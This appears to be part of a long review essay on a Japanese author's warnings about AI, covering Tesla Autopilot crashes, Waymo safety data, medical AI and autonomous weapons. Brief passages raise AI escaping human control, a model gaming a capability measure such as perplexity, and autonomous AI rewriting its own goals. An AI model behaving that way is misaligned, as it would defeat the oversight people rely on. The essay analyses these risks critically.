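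AI companies no longer discuss superintelligence as a distant prospect. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

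They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and better models score lower. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. A model can become more dangerous without predicting text better, for example by learning to use tools.

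Altman and Brockman have products to sell, and talk of superintelligence may make those products seem more impressive. However, a binding limit would cost their company money, and so far they have only proposed one. Kobayashi left open how much control people should keep. The dispute over perplexity suggests that even measuring what people are trying to control will be hard.

### Kobayashi among Japanese writers on AI

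Kobayashi and Kurihara both fear autonomous weapons, but Kobayashi treats greater autonomy in AI mainly as a loss of human control, while Kurihara wants Japan to build autonomous AI. Kurihara regards most existing AI as a tool, an extension of the pocket calculator. He calls a machine automatic if its makers set its purpose, and autonomous if it has goals of its own and can find new ways to reach them. A robot vacuum cleaner is therefore automatic, even if it seems to have a will of its own. Kurihara admits that autonomous AI will be harder to control and says it must never rewrite its own goals. But he thinks AI can live alongside people and support their creativity only if it can respond to new situations.

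Toru Nishigaki, an information scholar, denies that machines can be autonomous. In *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, a 2019 review of Nishigaki's book *AI原論* (2018), Yamamoto explains that Nishigaki sees living things as changing their own rules of behaviour in ways no outsider can fully observe or predict. A machine gets its rules from outside, and people could in principle inspect them, even if that is hard in practice. For Kobayashi, this difficulty is the whole problem. A doctor who has to act on a diagnosis today isn't helped by knowing that someone could in principle explain it.

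Nishigaki also thinks the idea of the singularity contradicts itself, because its believers want to reach perfect knowledge by copying the human brain, which is imperfect. This is a good argument against promises of perfect knowledge, but a machine doesn't need perfect knowledge to surpass people, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

Nishigaki's account of responsibility is more useful, and it fills a gap in Kobayashi's. He warns that when people and AI make decisions together, nobody may be able to tell whose judgement was at fault, and those who run the system can then blame the machine. He fears that they will present its output as an oracle. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises a similar warning from Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can mistake human choices for machine autonomy. Kobayashi's phrase "human out of the loop" invites this mistake, because removing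 the human is always somebody's decision.

The philosopher Yasuo Deguchi of Kyoto University questions whether people should be in charge. According to the university's description of one of his books, the debate tends to split between AI ruling people and AI serving as their slave, and he proposes friendship instead. His April 2026 slides, *AI時代に人間は不要か？*, support a similar idea with the history of measurement. From the late 19th century, physicists measured the speed of light by both optical and electromagnetic methods, and the results often disagreed. They came to accept that every method has its own systematic error, and that comparing methods helps to expose it. Deguchi thinks AI and human intelligence could reveal each other's biases in the same way. This is a reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the two disagree and there is no time to compare.

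Official Japanese bodies have also worried about control. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) notes that a council of Japan's Cabinet Office warned of "overdependence" on AI and robots, a concern close to Kobayashi's. A 2026 report on AI from the Japan Science and Technology Agency's research strategy centre goes further. Its table of AI risks lists superintelligence and the creation of unsuitable sub-goals together under unexpected behaviour and loss of control. Kobayashi treated superintelligence and loss of control as separate threats.

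In June 2026 the business magazine *Toyo Keizai* published *AIはすごすぎて脅威なのか､それとも欠陥があるから問題か？*, an essay by Hiroaki Sakuma, a director of Japan's AI Governance Association. Sakuma asks whether AI is a threat because it is too powerful or a problem because it is flawed. Kobayashi would answer that it is both, because in his account AI is dangerous when it performs well enough for people to hand over control but still makes mistakes they cannot predict or explain.

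None of this shows that he shaped the Japanese debate. Kurihara's article and Yamamoto's review do not cite him, and similar ideas about human control had already appeared in English. His clearest documented influence is on his translator, 文, who also listed *AIの衝撃* among the references. 文 writes in the preface that the 2017 book was chosen because few books available in Korea both explained AI simply and properly warned of its dangers.

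## His three cases: cars, medicine and weapons

Kobayashi draws his main evidence in *AIが人間を殺す日* from cars, medicine and weapons, where an AI mistake can kill. He wants people to keep some control over the machine in all three fields. Events since 2017 support several of his worries, but they also show that people supervising a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it.

### The Florida crash

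On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's software that keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed while the driver watches the road. A lorry coming the other way turned left across Brown's path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and Brown died. In 文's translation, Kobayashi predicts that history will record this as the first accident in which an AI's misjudgement killed someone.

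He gives the car's speed as 65 miles an hour, but that was the speed limit. The car was going 74, according to vehicle data in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but does not regulate vehicles. Brown had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot, according to *NTSB*, an article on the findings in the trade magazine EHS Today.

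The road safety regulator NHTSA (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration) also investigated, and calculated in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that Brown could have seen the lorry for at least seven seconds. At 74 miles an hour, that gave him about 230 metres to react, but he neither braked nor steered.

The car did not brake either, because its emergency braking worked only when the camera and the radar both detected the same obstacle. The camera's software had learned to recognise vehicles from pictures of their rear ends, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. Neither was suited to detecting the side of a crossing trailer. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed its system to brake for crossing traffic.

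Investigators could explain the failure in some detail, so the crash is a poor example of the black box problem. It is a better example of Kobayashi's other point, that drivers who don't understand a system's limits will trust it too much.

### Whether the regulator excused Tesla

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Kobayashi argues that this meant only that Autopilot matched its specification. Tesla had told drivers that the system was not self-driving, but he says its advertising suggested that it nearly was. He accuses NHTSA of tolerating the exaggeration, and thinks the American government put the growth of its car industry ahead of protecting consumers.

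NHTSA was more cautious than he suggests. It wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. It also chose not to examine complaints about the name "Autopilot", so it didn't clear the advertising. That choice is open to criticism, because a misleading name can cause the inattention that NHTSA blamed on the driver.

Investigators later put more of the blame on Tesla. In September 2017 the NTSB concluded that the lorry driver had failed to give way, that Brown had relied too much on the automation, and that Tesla's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system gave the driver "far too much leeway", Good Morning America reported. In 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry at Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB faulted Tesla for failing to restrict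 the system to the conditions it was designed for.

NHTSA eventually changed course. Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers. The following April, NHTSA said it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been reaching for his phone, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

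Kobayashi's complaint about advertising has also held up. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. Senator Markey's office (2026) cites the ruling in a letter to NHTSA.

### The claimed 40% fall in crashes

Kobayashi was less sceptical about a statistic in Tesla's favour. NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars fell by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Kobayashi suggests that the agency had weighed this benefit against the system's risks. The calculation compared crashes in which an airbag went off:

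- Before installation: 86 crashes ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles
- After installation: 192 crashes ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

These figures covered all driving, including miles with Autosteer switched off. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small American consultancy, found a more serious flaw after suing the government for the data. *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) explains that many cars had one mileage reading from some time before the installation and another from some time after it, and that NHTSA left out the miles in between. This omission inflated the crash rates, especially the rate before installation. If the cars had driven about 106 million miles before installation, the whole fall in the crash rate would disappear.

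Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete records. Among those, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. But these cars were a small and possibly unusual group, so the data are too poor to show whether Autosteer made crashes more or less likely. The consultancy's model also implied, oddly, that driving further made a crash less likely. NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the criticism.

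A similar dispute continues over Tesla's newer software, Full Self-Driving, which still requires a driver to supervise it. According to Senator Edward Markey's office, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal objected in June 2026 that Tesla counts a crash against the software only if the software was on in the five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The difference matters because a driver may take over just before a crash that the software has made hard to avoid.

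### Mode confusion

Kobayashi thinks partly automated cars carry a special danger that engineers call mode confusion, in which drivers are unsure whether they or the automatic system are in control. For example, a driver may nudge the wheel and switch off the automatic steering without noticing. The car then drifts while the driver waits for it to correct itself.

Kobayashi calls mode confusion a main cause of accidents involving Autopilot and says NHTSA's investigation confirmed it. NHTSA did find such incidents, but described them as isolated events with different causes and saw no pattern pointing to a design defect. Mode confusion doesn't explain the Florida crash either. Brown had raised the car's set speed less than two minutes earlier, and there is no sign that he had forgotten Autopilot was on, so he seems to have stopped watching the road.

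Brown's death is a problem for Kobayashi's remedy of keeping a human in the loop, because Brown was in the loop and could have braked at any moment. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and takes away the practice they need to deal with those failures. Better automation can make this worse, since a driver who sees a system work for months has less reason to keep watching.

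Kobayashi recognises that partial automation has this flaw, and notes that Google wanted to go straight to cars that need no driver. But he doesn't say how a car could keep a person in control without relying on that person's attention.

### Cars without drivers

For a clue to how the two approaches would turn out, Kobayashi uses 14 months of road-test data from seven companies, which California's vehicle department published in January 2016. He rightly divides the number of times a person had to take over by the distance driven, since a company that tests more will have more takeovers. Google was far ahead on both distance and reliability, while Daimler's staff had to take over at least once every few kilometres.

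Tesla reported no test miles, although it was already selling Autopilot. Kobayashi agrees with a *Washington Post* article that Tesla was using its customers as test drivers. He cites early Autopilot cars that steered towards motorway exits unprompted until Tesla corrected the fault in an update. He finds fixing faults after release acceptable for phone software but not for cars. The lack of reported miles is weaker evidence than he thinks, because California required reports only on self-driving prototypes and Tesla classed Autopilot as driver assistance.

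Google has kept its lead, and its self-driving project is now Waymo. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. By June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on comparable roads (0.01 per million miles, against 0.21), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

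Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but researchers at an institute funded by American insurers also found that its cars crash much less often than people. The cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix down to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars did slightly worse than people on a small sample, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The cars were also 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle, the researchers report in *Rise of the machines*.

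The comparison has limits. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at that rate human drivers would cause only three or four over the whole distance Waymo's cars have driven. The results also don't cover other companies' cars.

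Even so, they count heavily against Kobayashi's fear of cars without a steering wheel. He took the case for such cars seriously, citing an estimate that human error causes 94% of American accidents, but asked whether machines deserved more trust than people. So far, Waymo's cars do deserve more trust than human drivers in the cities where they operate.

He was more accurate about how self-driving cars would fail. He had expected a car to stop driving itself when the situation contradicted its rules, and he described Nissan's plan for staff in a control centre to take over. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this first. So many requests came in at once that the staff couldn't keep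 up, and cars were left waiting.

### Watson and the doctor who disagrees

Kobayashi's medical case begins with a woman in her sixties who entered a University of Tokyo hospital in January 2015 with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Two anti-cancer drugs failed over six months. In July, doctors gave her genetic data to Watson, an IBM system known for winning the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* that could search huge numbers of medical papers. Its analysis pointed to secondary leukaemia, a form that develops after an earlier blood disorder or treatment. The doctors changed her drugs, and she went home two months later. Kobayashi says this was probably the first time AI had saved a human life.

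One recovery can't show how often Watson helped. Kobayashi adds that in about 30% of roughly 1,000 American cancer cases, Watson proposed treatments the doctors had not considered, but those treatments weren't necessarily good ones.

He is more interested in what happens when doctor and machine disagree. Suppose 90 papers out of 100 recommend treatment A and ten recommend treatment B. B may still be right for a particular patient, because medicine is not decided by majority vote. But if the doctor chooses B and the patient dies, people will ask why the doctor ignored a machine that is usually correct. Kobayashi fears that doctors will find it easier to defer to the machine, and compares them to professional players of shogi (Japanese chess) who treat a program's moves as the right answers.

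A simple example shows how hard the choice is. Suppose the machine is right on 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses and the doctor on 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 26 times, with the machine right in 18 of those cases (0.9 × 0.2) and the doctor in eight (0.1 × 0.8). A doctor who always defers will be right 90 times out of 100. To do better, the doctor must overrule the machine only in selected cases and be right in more than half of them.

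Knowing the reasons for a recommendation helps a doctor choose a treatment. Watson had a tool that let doctors trace which papers and steps had led to its suggestion, but they cannot do this with a deep learning system. Kobayashi therefore thinks deep learning makes the dilemma worse. He imagines a doctor telling a family that nobody knows why the machine recommends a treatment, but that they should try it anyway.

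Watson failed because it wasn't good enough. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million. In 2018 the medical news site *STAT* reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations, though it found no evidence that they had harmed a patient. Many doctors stopped finding Watson useful, whereas Kobayashi had worried that they would trust it too much. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of Watson Health to an investment firm.

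### Deep Patient

His example of a medical black box is Deep Patient, developed at Mount Sinai hospital in New York. He writes that it analyzed about 76,000 patients' records and predicted 78 diseases, including schizophrenia, so accurately that its makers were astonished.

Riccardo Miotto and colleagues give a more modest account in *Deep Patient* (2016). They trained the network on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested it on the 76,000, who were a separate group. The network learned to compress each record into 500 numbers from which it could rebuild the original, even after the researchers had deleted parts at random. A conventional program then used those numbers to estimate the patient's risk of each disease over the next year. A doctor can't find the reasons for an estimate in these numbers or in the network's weights.

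Averaged over the 78 diseases, the system scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If it compared a patient who later developed a disease with one who did not, it would rate the first as higher risk 77% of the time. The best rival method scored about 0.70, so the improvement was real, but Kobayashi exaggerates when he says the system left every other method far behind. His point about missing reasons is sound, but the predictions were also often wrong, which gave a doctor in 2016 a more basic ground for caution.

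### Doctors working with AI

Recent studies suggest that doctors can benefit from AI without understanding its reasons, depending on how they use it. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still made the decisions. According to results published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI group did at least as well, and its radiologists had 44% less reading.

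Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their recovery showed no clear difference between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped to run the study.

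Other results support Kobayashi's fear of dependence. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors in Pakistan written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and deliberately put errors in the advice for half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received sound advice, although all had been trained to use AI critically.

Dependence may also weaken skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish specialists who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When working without it, they found growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. If AI caused the decline, oversight by doctors will gradually become a weaker safeguard.

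The Nairobi system offers a partial answer, since clinicians formed their own view before the software commented. That gives them some practice and something to compare with its advice. Kobayashi asks who should make the final decision, but whether the clinician or the software gives an opinion first may matter as much.

### From tool to combatant

Kobayashi argues that AI weapons differ from all earlier military technology. Catapults, guns and nuclear bombs increased the range or force of an attack, but commanders and soldiers still decided whom to attack. AI weapons take over part of that decision, which in his view makes them combatants in a person's place rather than tools.

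Kobayashi sees the United States as the leader in AI weapons. Russia and China had caught up with its nuclear and precision-guided weapons, so the Pentagon turned to AI to regain its advantage. His main example is LRASM, an American anti-ship missile that uses pattern recognition to find its target. He also lists Israel's Harpy, which attacks radar stations, and a sentry robot that South Korea placed near its border with North Korea. He says all three can determine autonomously when to attack.

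These weapons differ more than he acknowledges. People choose the mission before they launch an LRASM, and South Korean officials said a soldier had to approve any shot by the sentry robot. Harpy comes closest to his description, because it picks out a radar station without further human approval. But Harpy dates from around 1990 and doesn't need deep learning. A landmine, which is far older, also kills without anyone choosing the victim. Some weapons selected targets long before modern AI, which has mainly widened the range of things they can recognise.

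The word "combatant" is also misleading, because a missile, unlike a combatant, cannot refuse an unlawful order or stand trial for obeying one.

### Promises of human judgement

Kobayashi doubts the Pentagon's promise that commanders and soldiers will make the final decision to attack, because he finds its wording abstract and open to interpretation. He presumably means Directive 3000.09 of 2012, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that phrase when it revised the directive in 2023. Kobayashi is right about the wording, because the revised rules require testing and senior review for many autonomous weapons but don't require a person to approve each target.

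The limits of the policy became clearer in early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either, but would not let a supplier restrict how it used the models.

Even a rule requiring human approval might achieve little. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and that some spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied that it let software select people to attack and said its analysts had to check each target independently. If Abraham's sources were right, people approved the attacks but exercised very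 little judgement.

International rules are weaker still. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among those opposed. Meanwhile, the war in Ukraine has given armies a reason to want more autonomy in their drones, since jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator.

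The US and China, the two leading AI powers, have moved closer in what they say. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Xi discussed AI with Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

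Neither government has explained how the other could check such a promise, and Bessent's version requires less than China's. An officer who sends a Harpy to search an area for radar stations is involved in the decision, even if nobody knows which station it will hit.
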